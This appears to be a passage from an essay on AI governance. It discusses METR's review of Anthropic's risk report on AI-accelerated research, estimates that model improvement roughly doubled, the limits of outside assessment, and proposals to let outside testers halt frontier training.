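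In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

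METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

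A company and its critics could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether progress had doubled. The assessment also took 11 weeks, even though METR's staff worked inside the company and interviewed about 15 employees. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger would arrive in little more than 11 weeks. A government that had only the version METR published also could not easily check the conclusion, because of Anthropic's redactions.

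Anthropic has nevertheless done more than its written commitments require. It gave METR access without controlling METR's main conclusions, and delaying the training of its next model is a competitive sacrifice when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He also promises to stop if safe AI comes to seem impossible, without specifying what evidence would change his mind or who else could make that judgment.

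In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection, because outside testers could block training as well as releases. To make a halt dependable, the law would also need to state what level of risk triggers a halt and require evidence that safety research is reducing that risk quickly enough.
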